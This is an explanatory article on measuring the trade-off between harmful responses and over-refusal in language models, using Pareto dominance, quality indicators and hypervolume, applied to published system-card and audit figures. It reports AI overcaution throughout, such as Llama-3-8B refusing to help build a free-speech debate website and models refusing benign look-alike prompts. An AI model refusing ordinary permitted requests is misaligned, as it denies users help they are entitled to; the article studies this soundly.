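# Comparing the safety and capability trade-offs of AI models without a reference point

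## Frontiers, dominance and quality indicators

Developers train large language models to be helpful, but also to decline requests whose answers would help someone do harm. These aims partly conflict, because a developer can often make a model safer by letting it refuse more ordinary questions. Each way of setting up a model gives a pair of scores, one for safety and one for helpfulness, so comparing two models means comparing two sets of pairs. Researchers in multiobjective optimisation, the field that looks for good solutions under several aims at once, have worked on this problem for decades. They compare sets using functions called quality indicators. The best known, hypervolume, requires a reference point, which is a point with bad scores from which to measure, but several other indicators don't need one.

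### Where safety and helpfulness conflict

When developers strengthen safety training, a model can refuse more of the truly harmful prompts but also start to refuse prompts that merely look harmful. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example of a programmer asking how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a running computer program. The question is routine, but it shares most of its words with a request for help killing a neighbour's pet python without getting caught. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) reports a real case in which Llama-3-8B refused to help someone build a website for debate about free speech.

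The harmful-response rate is the share of harmful requests on which the model facilitates the harm, and the over-refusal rate is the share of benign requests that it declines. Both are percentages, and lower is better. Some developers publish the complement of the first, a "harmless response rate", so a published 97% becomes a harmful-response rate of 3%. With the harmful-response rate written first, a perfect model scores (0, 0) and a model that refuses everything scores (0, 100). An operating point is the pair of scores that one model gets in one configuration, for instance with or without a system prompt (standing instructions that come before the user's messages).

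The two rates don't measure the quality of refusals. *PsychoSafe* (2026) argues that helpfulness and harm prevention are "not necessarily opposing objectives", because a model can decline a request and still support the person who made it. Prompts built on that idea raised the quality of refusals by 28.1% over a generic baseline. An over-refusal rate would not show this gain, because it counts a kind refusal and a curt one alike.

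### Three meanings of "frontier"

Discussions of this trade-off use the word "frontier" for three different things.

A frontier can be the curve a single model traces as someone varies a setting. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) strengthened an internal signal for refusal and found that refusals of harmful and benign prompts rose together. The harmful-response rate falls along such a curve as the over-refusal rate rises.

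Another is the frontier across models, made up of the models that no other model beats on both rates. Al Hasan and Biswas plotted 21 open-weight models (models whose internal parameters anyone can download) in this way. They reported these figures for five of them on OR-Bench, a collection of test prompts:

| Model | Harmful-response rate (%) | Over-refusal rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon-3-7B | 0.00 | 9.47 |
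| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.16 | 0.80 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.30 | 11.12 |
| Airavata-7B | 11.70 | 40.70 |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 29.71 | 0.26 |

Qwen-2.5-7B beats Llama-3-8B and Airavata-7B on both rates, so neither of those can be on the frontier. Among these five models, Falcon, Qwen and DeepSeek remain. Across all 21 models the two rates were almost uncorrelated (r = −0.03), but this is weak evidence that no trade-off exists. Models differ in how well they distinguish harmful requests from benign ones, and those differences can hide a trade-off that appears in each model when its developer adjusts it.

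"Frontier" can also mean the limit of what any method can attain. *Multi-Objective Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning* (Karl, Pielok and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes this true Pareto front from the estimate that a search algorithm returns. Nobody knows the true front for language models. Outsiders know even a single model's frontier only through a finite set of operating points, called its approximation set.

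Adding a cautious system prompt usually moves a model along its frontier, producing fewer harmful responses but more refusals. Shifting the frontier brings the curve itself closer to (0, 0), so that either harmful responses or refusals can fall without the other rising.

In *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, Plaut (2026) tried to shift the frontier between safety and helpfulness. The experiment used ToolEmu, a benchmark of 144 tasks in which a model acts through simulated tools and another model grades it from 0 to 3 on safety and on helpfulness (higher is better on both). Plaut trained four open-weight models on examples of better and worse behaviour, for safety alone, for helpfulness alone, for one after the other, and for both at once. The changes in the two scores fell along a single downward line (R² = 0.77) rather than showing a shift, and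 training for both at once produced another point on that line.

The training data contained examples of better behaviour. An agent that looked up what it needed before acting typically scored 3 for both safety and helpfulness. One grader gave GPT-5.1 2.51 for safety and 2.60 for helpfulness, compared with 1.39 and 2.25 for the untrained Llama 3.1 8B. So the line was not the limit of what models in general can achieve. Plaut leaves open whether these four models stayed on it because of the training method, a shortage of data for the joint aim, or something deeper.

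### Why the trade-off exists

Researchers call the capability that a model loses through safety training the alignment tax. Young (2026), in *What Is the Alignment Tax?*, gives it a geometric definition. The theory treats a model's internal state as a point in a space of many dimensions, and assumes that "safer" is one direction in that space and "more capable" another, with an angle α between them. Training nudges the state by a step of length at most B. The safety gain ΔS is the distance that the step covers in the safety direction, and the capability change ΔC is the distance that it covers in the capability direction. The best safety gain for a given capability change is then

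ΔS = ΔC cos α + sin α √(B² − ΔC²).

At 90 degrees, the model can gain the full B of safety with no change in capability. At 120 degrees, it can gain 0.87B of safety with no change in capability, but gaining the remaining 0.13B lowers capability by 0.5B. At 180 degrees, each unit of safety gained lowers capability by one unit.

Young summarises the angle α as a tax rate τ, which equals cos² α for a single capability. The free safety gain is B√(1 − τ). Young names three regimes: "free" when τ is near 0, "entangled" when it is near 1, and a trade-off regime in between. The description of the entangled regime is hard to reconcile with the formula. Young places it at angles near zero and writes that gaining safety there reduces capability almost one for one, but at α = 0 the formula reduces to ΔS = ΔC, so the two rise together. Safety gains reduce capability in this way when the angle is near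 180 degrees. Because τ is a square, it has the same value in both cases, so a high τ means only that safety cannot change while capability stays fixed.

The more useful part of the theory splits τ into two parts. One comes from overlap intrinsic to the tasks. Persuasion and manipulation, for example, may draw on the same skill at modelling a reader, and a larger model would not separate them. The other arises because a model packs many unrelated features into limited dimensions. This part shrinks as models get wider, as long as the number of unrelated capabilities grows more slowly than the width. Young proposes to test this by measuring the tax task by task across models of different sizes. No one has yet done so, and the theory covers only small nudges and average prompts and depends on the assumption of straight directions.

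Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, looked for the conflict inside trained networks. A reward model scores candidate answers, and developers use its scores as the training signal for a chat model. The two researchers trained 54 small ones, some on helpfulness, some on harmlessness and some on both. On XSTest, which pairs unsafe prompts with similar safe ones, the average shares of correct preferences were:

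| Trained on | Prompts that call for refusal (%) | Prompts that call for an answer (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 99 | 6 |
| Helpfulness | 12 | 91 |
| Both | 86 | 64 |

Joint training produced a reasonable compromise, though each specialist model was still better at the aim it was trained for. About half of the neurons most active for one aim were also among the most active for the other, compared with 30% expected by chance. When Tanwar and Atanasova switched off these shared neurons, the jointly trained models lost 10 points of accuracy on harmlessness tasks and 4.4 on helpfulness tasks. Switching off the neurons specific to one aim lowered accuracy by at most 1.2 points.

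They then copied the shared neurons' activity from each specialist into the jointly trained model. On harmlessness tasks, the two transplants tended to push its behaviour in opposite directions, with an agreement score of −0.5 on a scale from −1 to 1. On helpfulness tasks, the score was −0.04, which is close to no pattern. The evidence of conflict within the same neurons therefore comes only from the harmlessness tasks, and from GPT-2 and SmolLM2, which are far smaller than the models now in public use.

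### Dominance between points and between sets

Whatever the cause of the trade-off, comparing two models that each have several operating points remains a problem. *Performance Assessment of Multiobjective Optimizers* (Zitzler, Thiele and colleagues, 2003) sets out the relations that later work uses.

A point a weakly dominates a point b if a is at least as good as b on every objective. With two objectives to minimize, this means a₁ ≤ b₁ and a₂ ≤ b₂, where a = (a₁, a₂) and b = (b₁, b₂). If at least one inequality is strict, a dominates b. Two points are incomparable if neither weakly dominates the other.

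An invented example shows how this extends to sets. Two models, A and B, each have three configurations:

| Configuration | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | (1, 6) | (2, 8) |
| Default | (3, 5) | (4, 3) |
| Permissive | (6, 4) | (7, 1) |

The curves for A and B cross. A's strict point dominates B's strict point, but B's default point dominates A's permissive point. The two default points are incomparable because A gives fewer harmful responses and B gives fewer needless refusals.

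One set weakly dominates another if every point in the second is weakly dominated by some point in the first. A does not weakly dominate B because B's permissive point has an over-refusal rate of 1%, which no configuration of A reaches. Nor does B weakly dominate A, since no configuration of B gets harmful responses down to 1%. The sets are therefore incomparable. They would remain so even if A's developer cut both rates by one percentage point in every configuration, because A's lowest over-refusal rate would still be 3%.

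One set is "better" than another if it weakly dominates the other and is not weakly dominated in return. Suppose A gains a fourth configuration at (8, 2). The enlarged set is better because it covers everything in the old one, and nothing in the old one covers (8, 2). *Dominance Move* (Li and Yao, 2017) calls this the most general and weakest form of superiority between sets. To accept it, a user only has to prefer fewer errors of either kind.

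Even this modest requirement often leaves two sets unranked. Li and Yao note that sets are typically incomparable in practice, and the example shows that one extreme point that the other set cannot match is enough to make them so.

### Quality indicators

A unary quality indicator assigns a number to one approximation set, and a pairwise indicator assigns a number to an ordered pair of sets. According to Zitzler and colleagues, people use these numbers to judge how much better one set is than another or, if neither is better, in which respects one is ahead. Both judgments depend on assumptions about the user's preferences, which comparing sets by dominance alone avoids.

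Coverage, a simple pairwise indicator, is the fraction of one set's points that the other set weakly dominates. A weakly dominates one of B's three points and B weakly dominates one of A's three, so coverage is one third in each direction and the two sets tie.

One possible unary indicator adds the two rates at each point and averages the sums. Model A scores (7 + 8 + 10) / 3 = 8.3. Adding the extra configuration at (8, 2) raises its average to 8.75, which is worse, although the enlarged set is better by definition and still contains every earlier option. Li, Chen and Yao (2020), in *How to Evaluate Solutions in Pareto-based Search-Based Software Engineering?*, warn against averages and similar summaries because they can favour a set that no user would ever prefer.

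An indicator is Pareto-compliant if it never scores a dominated set better than the set that dominates it. Authors differ on how strict the definition should be. *R2 v2* (2024) reserves the term for indicators that always give the dominating set a strictly better value, as hypervolume does, and calls those that allow ties weakly compliant. Neither kind of compliance constrains how an indicator ranks incomparable sets, so two fully compliant indicators can rank A and B in opposite orders without either being wrong.

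The order then depends on which qualities each indicator rewards. Li, Chen and Yao list four: closeness to the best attainable trade-offs, spread (how wide a range the set covers), evenness of spacing, and the number of points. In the example, B has the wider spread because its over-refusal runs from 1 to 8, while A's runs from 4 to 6. Most indicators combine several of these qualities. *Analyzing the Landscape of the Indicator-based Subset Selection Problem* (2025) describes seven indicators, of which six combine closeness with the diversity of the points and one measures diversity alone. Zitzler and colleagues showed that indicators of diversity alone can give the better set the lower value.

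Evenness and the number of points are especially suspect as quality indicators for language models. An optimisation algorithm produces its own set of points, so a sparse or uneven set is a fault of the algorithm, whereas a model's operating points depend on which configurations someone chose to test. A developer who tests one version under two system prompts and the next under five will publish more points for the newer version even if the two behave identically.

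## What AI developers report from one model to the next

To publish a model's frontier, a developer would have to test the model at many settings and report the harmful-response rate and over-refusal rate at each. Anthropic's September 2026 figures consist of two operating points for most models. Google DeepMind's July 2026 figures are changes from the previous model, and a 2025 study by OpenAI compares models by averages and win rates. None of the three traces a curve, and only Anthropic's figures can be plotted directly on a chart of one rate against the other.

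### Anthropic's two operating points

A system card is a developer's report on its tests of a new model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, covers one model under two names. Fable is for general use and has extra safeguards, while Mythos has fewer and is open only to vetted users. The card also gives results for three earlier Claude models: Opus 5, Sonnet 5, and the previous Fable and Mythos pair.

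Anthropic used one set of harmful prompts and one set of benign prompts on sensitive subjects. Both sets cover 16 policy areas and seven languages (Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Russian). Each prompt is a single request, with no conversation before it. Anthropic ran both sets on the API, the interface that programmers use, without a system prompt. It also ran them on its consumer site, claude.ai, with a system prompt. With harmless response rates converted to harmful-response rates, the results in percent are:

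| Model | Harmful, API | Over-refusal, API | Harmful, claude.ai | Over-refusal, claude.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 5.33 ± 0.73 | 0.00 | 0.47 ± 0.08 | 0.34 ± 0.06 |
| Fable 5 | 3.06 ± 0.21 | 0.01 ± 0.01 | 0.46 ± 0.07 | 0.59 ± 0.08 |
| Opus 5 | 3.66 ± 0.16 | 0.09 ± 0.02 | 1.46 ± 0.14 | 0.47 ± 0.08 |
| Sonnet 5 | 3.33 ± 0.15 | 0.59 ± 0.05 | 0.80 ± 0.07 | 1.54 ± 0.10 |
| Mythos 5 | 2.91 ± 0.20 | 0.03 ± 0.02 | – | – |

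Mythos 5 has only an API point because Anthropic doesn't offer it on claude.ai.

In all four models with two data points, the system prompt lowers harmful responses and raises refusals, as one would expect from movement along a frontier. The amounts vary by model. Harmful responses fall by 4.86 points and refusals rise by 0.34 points for Fable 5.1, compared with 2.53 and 0.95 points for Sonnet 5.

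Whether Fable 5.1 improves on Fable 5 depends on the measure and on where the model is used. On the API, Fable 5.1 has the highest harmful-response rate of the five models and the lowest over-refusal rate. On claude.ai, its harmful-response rate is almost the same as Fable 5's, and it refuses fewer benign requests. Anthropic calls the results mixed.

Taken at face value, the figures rank few of these models by dominance. Fable 5.1 and Fable 5 are each better than Sonnet 5, since each has a point that beats each of Sonnet 5's. The other four pairs among the models with two points are incomparable, some only narrowly. For example, Fable 5 would be better than Opus 5 if its over-refusal rate on claude.ai were 0.12 percentage points lower.

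According to the card, most of the gap between Fable 5.1's high API figure and Opus 5's comes from prompts about illegal substances. In one case the model declined to name a dose for injection but described in detail how to make an injection safer. Anthropic deliberately grades this test conservatively, so its graders flagged many such answers for their procedural detail, even when the answers discouraged drug use. Some of the 5.33% therefore consists of answers that a harm-reduction worker might defend.

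### Why two points make only a rough frontier

Two points give little information about the curve between them. Anthropic could reach some intermediate positions by applying the system prompt to a random share of conversations. At half, Fable 5.1 would average (2.90, 0.17), halfway between its published points. The published figures don't show whether a milder system prompt would do better or worse than that, or how far a stricter one could reduce harmful responses.

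The claude.ai system prompt contains instructions for the whole product, including safety instructions, so it does more than adjust how cautious the model is. Anthropic can also rewrite it at each release. Better results on claude.ai may therefore be due as much to better instructions as to a better model.

Some of the published points are averages over settings. Recent Claude models can "think", or write out reasoning before they answer, and users can turn this off in some models. Where both settings are available, Anthropic pools the results into one figure, so each pair of numbers in the table may combine two operating points. Fable 5.1 always thinks, so each of its points describes one setting.

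The figures also average over subjects, and the system prompt's effect varies by subject. On single requests about child safety, Fable 5 scored a perfect (0, 0) on the API and (0, 0.45) with the system prompt, so the prompt added refusals when there were already no harmful responses to prevent. By contrast, Fable 5.1 behaved appropriately from start to finish in 84% of long conversations about child safety on the API and in 100% on claude.ai. That test has no benign counterpart, so it measures safety but not over-refusal.

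The largest omission is the safeguards that surround a model in production, such as classifiers that block requests on dangerous subjects. Anthropic ran the tests in the table without them. At Fable 5's launch, Anthropic redirected queries on some topics to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and warned that this would sometimes affect harmless requests. Redirects occurred in less than 5% of sessions on average. Many may have been justified, and the figure measures sessions rather than prompts, so it can't be added to an over-refusal rate. But Fable 5's 0.01% over-refusal rate on the API excludes all of these redirects, so it doesn't reflect the experience of the users who encountered them.

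Developers can also change a model's operating point by adjusting these safeguards, without releasing a new model. In August 2026, Anthropic cut Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false alarms, as Constantin reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). It still blocked work with both peaceful and harmful uses, such as virology and toxicology.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the newer Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, reports a slightly lower harmless response rate than Opus 5's and describes over-refusal as rare. It describes a sharper trade-off when the model works as an agent, doing coding and computer tasks by itself. Of the models Anthropic compared, Opus 5.5 helped most often with benign and dual-use security tasks but refused malicious requests least often.

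Anthropic introduced Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Their system card still has a section on safeguards and harmlessness, as the outline in Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) shows. The September table ends with Fable 5.1.

### Google's changes from the previous model

Google DeepMind published model cards, its equivalent of system cards, for two new models in July 2026. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite* (2026) compares that model with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, and Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* (2026) compares that one with Gemini 3.5 Flash. For the automated safety tests, both cards give only the change in percentage points:

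| Test | 3.5 Flash-Lite against 3.1 Flash-Lite | 3.6 Flash against 3.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Text safety violations (lower is better) | −8.14 | −1.35 |
| Multilingual safety violations (lower is better) | −0.92 | −5.45 |
| Unjustified refusals (lower is better) | +5.32 | +0.25 |
| Tone of refusals (higher is better) | +3.04 | −3.31 |

Suppose the older Flash-Lite model violates the text safety policies on h percent of prompts and refuses r percent without good reason. The newer one then violates them on h − 8.14 percent and refuses r + 5.32 percent without good reason. The newer model is better on the first measure and worse on the second, so neither dominates the other, whatever h and r are. Neither of the two Flash models dominates the other either.

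The figures give very little information about the absolute rates of any of these models. Since no rate can fall below zero, h must be at least 8.14, and the newer Flash-Lite must refuse at least 5.32% of the borderline prompts without good reason. The update removed nine-tenths of the violations if h was 9, but less than a seventh if h was 60.

Readers can't work out where each model stands by adding up the changes from card to card, because Google keeps revising the tests and warns that the results are not directly comparable with those in earlier cards. They also can't compare Flash-Lite with Flash, because the two models' cards report changes from different starting models.

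Google calls the rise in Flash-Lite's unjustified refusals a "slight regression" and explains that the model is more likely to refuse sensitive topics to stay safe. That sounds like movement along a frontier. For each extra point of refusals, text violations fell by about 1.5 points in Flash-Lite and 5.4 points in 3.6 Flash. Both ratios are uncertain because Google's staff reviewed the flagged losses by hand and found that most were false positives or not egregious.

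### OpenAI's averages and win rates

*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes a training method that OpenAI used for GPT-5. Earlier training had taught models to judge the request and then either comply or refuse. The new method instead gives each answer a safety score s and a helpfulness score h, both from 0 to 1, and the model's reward is their product, h × s. A clearly unsafe answer therefore gets no reward however helpful it is, while a refusal that offers good alternatives can still get one.

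The researchers tested the method on two pairs of models. The first pair was GPT-5 Thinking and its predecessor o3, which was trained with the older method. These two models differ in many ways besides safety training, so the researchers also ran a controlled experiment with two versions of o4-mini that differed only in safety training.

The test used about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT traffic, and each model answered every prompt four times. An automated grader marked each answer safe or unsafe and scored its helpfulness from 1 (no value, such as a flat refusal) to 4 (a full answer). The researchers averaged the helpfulness scores over the safe answers only. GPT-5 Thinking gave safe answers more often than o3, by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 on malicious ones, and its average helpfulness was also higher.

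People then compared answers to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour, with three to five reviewers for each comparison. They didn't see OpenAI's safety policy and used their own judgment:

| Model | Share of answers judged safe | Share of comparisons won on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Thinking | 0.90 | 0.56 |
| o3 | 0.85 | 0.32 |
| Controlled pair, new method | 0.90 | 0.53 |
| Controlled pair, refusal training | 0.87 | 0.30 |

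The win rates in each pair add up to less than 1 because reviewers could declare a tie.

The controlled pair is good evidence that a training method can shift the frontier, which Plaut's experiment failed to do. But the gain wasn't uniform. On malicious prompts about illicit behaviour, the automated grader found slightly more unsafe answers from the model with the new training. Yuan and colleagues think these extra failures were probably mild. A harmful-response rate doesn't measure severity, which also differed between models. Among unsafe answers to prompts about biological risks, 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's posed moderate or high harm, against 42.7% of o3's.

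None of this places either model on the two axes, partly because helpfulness is averaged only over safe answers. Suppose a model answers 100 prompts, 90 safely with an average helpfulness of 3, and 10 unsafely. Its published helpfulness is 3. Its developer then trains it to refuse those 10 prompts flatly and changes nothing else. All 100 answers are now safe, but the 10 refusals score 1 each, so the average drops to 2.8. The model seems to have become less helpful, although its other 90 answers are the same. The average dropped because it now includes the refusals, and any two models with different shares of unsafe answers are likewise averaged over different sets of answers.

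The average also doesn't show the over-refusal rate, even when it covers only benign prompts. A model that refuses a third of them and fully answers the rest averages 3, the same as a model that gives every user a partial answer.

A win rate has a different weakness, which is that it depends on the opponent. GPT-5 Thinking won 0.56 against o3, and its win rate would be different against another model. One also cannot rank GPT-5 Thinking above the model that won 0.53 in the controlled pair, because the two faced different opponents. Win rates can even form a cycle. If reviewers rank three models A, B, C on one prompt, B, C, A on a second and C, A, B on a third, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each on two prompts out of three. Scores on a single helpfulness scale could not produce that pattern.

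The share of answers judged safe comes closest to a figure that can be compared across models, since it doesn't depend on the opposing model. But the reviewers' prompts mixed benign, dual-use and malicious requests, so the 10% of GPT-5 Thinking's answers judged unsafe is a share of its answers to all the prompts, not just the harmful ones.

### An outside audit of open-weight models

Outsiders can run the same tests on many developers' models, at least where the models are free to download. Al Hasan and Biswas tested their 21 models on OR-Bench and XSTest. They also used ToxiGen, which contains hate speech about demographic groups, and BOLD, which consists mostly of harmless prompts from Wikipedia. The models produced more than 7.1 million answers. A judge model, Llama-3.3-70B, labelled each one as a refusal, a safe answer or an unsafe answer, and a second judge, Qwen-2.5-32B, did the same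 as a check.

The audit's test stays fixed, so its scores can be compared across a series of versions, unlike those in Google's cards. On OR-Bench, Qwen-1.5-7B scored (4.30, 0.85), Qwen-2-7B scored (0.33, 2.91) and Qwen-2.5-7B scored (0.16, 0.80). The first update cut harmful responses (the first number) but raised refusals (the second), so those two versions are incomparable. The second update lowered both scores to below their original levels, so Qwen-2.5-7B dominates both earlier versions.

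Al Hasan and Biswas conclude that behaviour is fairly stable within a model family. For the Llama series, they cite over-refusal on ToxiGen, which went from 6.62% in Llama-2-7B to 8.61% in Llama-3.1-8B. The rate was 17.08% in Llama-3-8B, which came between the two, so it varied more across the series than a comparison of the other two models shows.

The full results also change the frontier across models. On OR-Bench, the larger Qwen-2.5-32B, at (0.00, 0.17), dominates Falcon-3-7B, Qwen-2.5-7B and DeepSeek-R1-7B. Mistral-7B, at (13.79, 0.04), is one of the few models it doesn't dominate. Whether a model is on this kind of frontier depends on which other models the auditors include.

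It depends on the prompts as well. These are three of the models on three of the collections, with the harmful-response rate first:

| Model | OR-Bench | XSTest | ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airavata-7B | (11.70, 40.70) | (8.67, 1.56) | (4.22, 50.04) |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | (29.71, 0.26) | (12.44, 0.00) | (0.22, 0.93) |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | (0.00, 0.17) | (0.00, 0.44) | (0.00, 2.58) |

Airavata-7B refuses two-fifths of the benign prompts in OR-Bench but hardly any in XSTest. Qwen-2.5-32B dominates DeepSeek-R1-7B on OR-Bench, but neither model dominates the other on the other two collections, because DeepSeek refuses fewer prompts there.

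The two judges agreed closely on over-refusal, with a correlation of 0.990 across models and collections, but the correlation was only 0.356 for harmful responses. Llama-3.1-8B had a harmful-response rate of 0.11% according to one judge and 1.12% according to the other. They differed most on answers that included disclaimers or gave indirect help, the same kinds of answers that raised Fable 5.1's figure under Anthropic's conservative grading.

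One of the two researchers checked 50 disputed cases by hand, and sided with the Llama judge in 47 and the Qwen judge in 41. Those counts are hard to interpret because they add up to 88, more than the 50 cases checked, and nobody can side with both judges where they disagree.

Like the developers' documents, the audit gives only one operating point for each model on each collection, because Al Hasan and Biswas ran every model in a single configuration, always taking the most probable next word. The audit also leaves out Claude, GPT and Gemini, whose developers don't release them for download.

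## Hypervolume and the choice of reference point

Hypervolume is the size of the region that a set of points dominates, bounded by a reference point with worse scores than any of them. With two rates, this size is an area. When the harmful-response rate is on the horizontal axis and the over-refusal rate is on the vertical axis, an operating point dominates everything above it and to its right. A reference point (H, R) bounds this region at H on the right and at R on top. A larger area is better.

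### Adding up rectangles

To compute the area, Auger, Bader and colleagues, in *Hypervolume-based Multiobjective Optimization*, divide it into upright rectangles. List the points from left to right as (x₁, y₁) to (xₙ, yₙ), leaving out any that another point in the set dominates, and write xₙ₊₁ for H. The area is the sum, over all the points, of

(xᵢ₊₁ − xᵢ)(R − yᵢ).

Each rectangle extends horizontally from its point to the next one, or to H for the last point, and vertically from its point up to R.

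Fable 5.1 has two operating points in Anthropic's September table, (0.47, 0.34) on claude.ai and (5.33, 0.00) on the API. With a reference point of (10, 10), the rectangles' areas are 4.86 × 9.66 = 46.95 and 4.67 × 10 = 46.70, which add up to 93.65. Fable 5 has points at (0.46, 0.59) and (3.06, 0.01), so its areas are 2.60 × 9.41 = 24.47 and 6.94 × 9.99 = 69.33, for a total of 93.80, which puts it ahead by 0.15.

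### Why the area respects dominance

If set A weakly dominates set B, A's region contains all of B's region, so A's area is at least as large. Suppose A also has a point that is better than the reference point on both rates and that no point in B weakly dominates. Then a small patch just above and to the right of that point lies in A's region but not in B's, so A's area is strictly larger.

The invented model A from earlier, with points at (1, 6), (3, 5) and (6, 4), has an area of 47 for a reference point of (10, 10). Adding a configuration at (8, 2) raises the area to 51, although the same addition made A's average of summed rates worse. With a reference point of (7, 8), adding the configuration would not change the area, because it would lie outside the region.

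Many indicators lack this property, and Auger and colleagues credit it for hypervolume's success. But it also lets a developer gain area by testing more configurations. Counting the halfway mixture of Fable 5.1's two configurations, at (2.90, 0.17), as a third point would add 0.41 to its area. With the reference point at (10, 10), that would put Fable 5.1 ahead of Fable 5, even though the model itself is no different. Fable 5 would be ahead again if Anthropic added the same kind of mixture for it.

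When two sets are incomparable under dominance, each dominates some area that the other doesn't, and hypervolume favors the set with the larger exclusive area. So a larger hypervolume proves only that the other set is not better in the dominance sense. The exclusive areas often extend to the edge of the reference region, so the position of that edge can affect the ranking.

### How the reference point changes the order

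Li and Yao use two sets, P and Q, to show that the choice of reference point can change which set has the larger hypervolume. With the reference point at (11, 9), P has a hypervolume of 44 and Q has 40. With the reference point at (10, 11), P has 48 and Q has 49.

The move takes one unit off the right of the reference region and adds two units to the top. The set that reaches furthest left gains the most from the extra height, because its new strip is the widest, while the set that reaches furthest down loses the most from the cut on the right. The invented models A and B swap ranks for the same reason. With a reference point of (7, 8), which combines the worst values in either set, A leads 17 to 15. With (10, 10), B leads 52 to 47.

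For the two Claude models, the effect can be worked out for every reference point that is worse than all four operating points. The areas are

Fable 5.1: 4.86(R − 0.34) + (H − 5.33)R = HR − 0.47R − 1.652

Fable 5: 2.60(R − 0.59) + (H − 3.06)(R − 0.01) = HR − 0.46R − 0.01H − 1.503

and subtracting the second from the first gives

0.01(H − R) − 0.149.

Fable 5.1 therefore leads when H exceeds R by more than 14.9 points, and Fable 5 leads when it doesn't:

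| Reference point (H, R) | Fable 5.1 | Fable 5 | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 10) | 93.65 | 93.80 | Fable 5 by 0.149 |
| (100, 100) | 9,951.35 | 9,951.50 | Fable 5 by 0.149 |
| (50, 100) | 4,951.35 | 4,952.00 | Fable 5 by 0.649 |
| (100, 50) | 4,974.85 | 4,974.50 | Fable 5.1 by 0.351 |

On the chart, Fable 5.1 alone dominates a block with an area of 2.59 × 0.25, about 0.65, because it refuses less on claude.ai. Fable 5 alone dominates a block with an area of 2.27 × 0.33, about 0.75, because it gives fewer harmful responses on the API. These blocks reflect the main differences between the models, and their size doesn't depend on the reference point.

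Each model also has a long strip to itself that is only 0.01 wide. Fable 5.1's strip lies between over-refusal rates of 0.00 and 0.01 and runs from a harmful-response rate of 5.33 to H. This strip exists because Fable 5.1 refused 0.00% of benign requests on the API while Fable 5 refused 0.01%, and it accounts for the 0.01H in the formula. Fable 5's strip lies between harmful-response rates of 0.46 and 0.47 and runs up to R.

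With H at 100, a gap of 0.01 points in over-refusal therefore contributes 0.95, more than either block. If Fable 5's API figure had been 0.00 instead of 0.01, the difference would be −0.01R − 0.118 and Fable 5 would lead for every reference point. Anthropic's margin of error for that figure is ±0.01.

### The corner at (100, 100)

One could object that (100, 50) is an odd choice because percentages have a natural worst corner at (100, 100). Running times and costs have no upper limit, but no model can do worse than to help with every harmful request and refuse every benign one. An analyst who always used this corner would not have to choose a reference point, and could add new models without changing old scores. Trivial models would also get sensible scores. A model that refuses everything, at (0, 100), would have an area of zero, and so would one that helps with everything, at (100, 0).

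Despite these advantages, a distant corner makes the measure very insensitive to most differences between good models. At (100, 100), the areas of Fable 5.1 and Fable 5 differ by 0.149 out of about 9,951, or 0.0015%. As shares of the whole square, the areas are 0.99513 and 0.99515.

The remaining comparison also depends on an odd quantity, the sum of a model's lowest harmful-response rate and its lowest over-refusal rate. With two operating points, the area at (100, 100) is 10,000 minus 100 times this sum, minus a small remainder. The sum is 0.47 for both models (0.47 + 0.00 for Fable 5.1 and 0.46 + 0.01 for Fable 5), so both lose 47, and their order depends on the remainders, which are 1.652 for Fable 5.1 and 1.503 for Fable 5.

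Fable 5.1 has its lowest harmful-response rate (0.47%) on claude.ai and its lowest over-refusal rate (0.00%) on the API, so no user gets both. The other two rates, which users of each product also encounter, affect only the remainder. Cutting the harmful-response rate on the API by one percentage point, from 5.33% to 4.33%, would add 0.34 to the area, while cutting it on claude.ai by only 0.01 percentage points would add almost 1.

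The corner is not a neutral reference point either. Someone who thinks a model is useless once it refuses half of all benign requests has a reason to set R at 50, and with that choice Fable 5.1 comes out ahead.

### Advice from multiobjective optimisation

Optimisation researchers usually place the reference point close to the sets they compare. According to *How to Specify a Reference Point in Hypervolume Calculation*, by Ishibuchi, Imada and colleagues, the usual guideline is to choose a point slightly worse than the nadir. The nadir combines the worst value on each objective among the Pareto-optimal points, meaning those that no other point dominates.

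The word "slightly" matters because a point on the edge of the region adds no area. None of the four Fable points dominates another, so in a comparison of these two models alone, the nadir is (5.33, 0.59). With the reference point exactly there, Fable 5.1's API point and Fable 5's claude.ai point add no area. Each model's score then comes from its one other configuration, and Fable 5 leads by 1.32 to 1.22.

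Researchers choose by habit how far beyond the nadir to place the reference point. Ishibuchi and colleagues list papers that used the same test problem with reference points 1%, 10%, 40% and 100% beyond the nadir, and one that used the nadir itself. These choices can be compared on a scale where the best value on each objective is 0, the nadir is 1, and r is the position of the reference point. For the two Fable models, r = 1.1 gives a reference point of (5.82, 0.65) and r = 2 gives (10.20, 1.18). Fable 5 leads from r = 1 to about 3.4, which covers every choice on that list, but Fable 5.1 leads at r = 10.

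That agreement supports the guideline, but it doesn't hold for every problem. Ishibuchi and colleagues searched for the 50-point sets with the largest hypervolume on three-objective test problems, for r between 1 and 10. On a triangular front, they found the same best set for every r from 1.1 upwards. On an inverted triangular front, the best points moved outwards as r grew, and at r = 10 all but one were on the front's edges, so comparisons on a front of that shape depend strongly on r. With five objectives, r = 1.1 was too small even for the triangular front, because the best set no longer covered the whole front.

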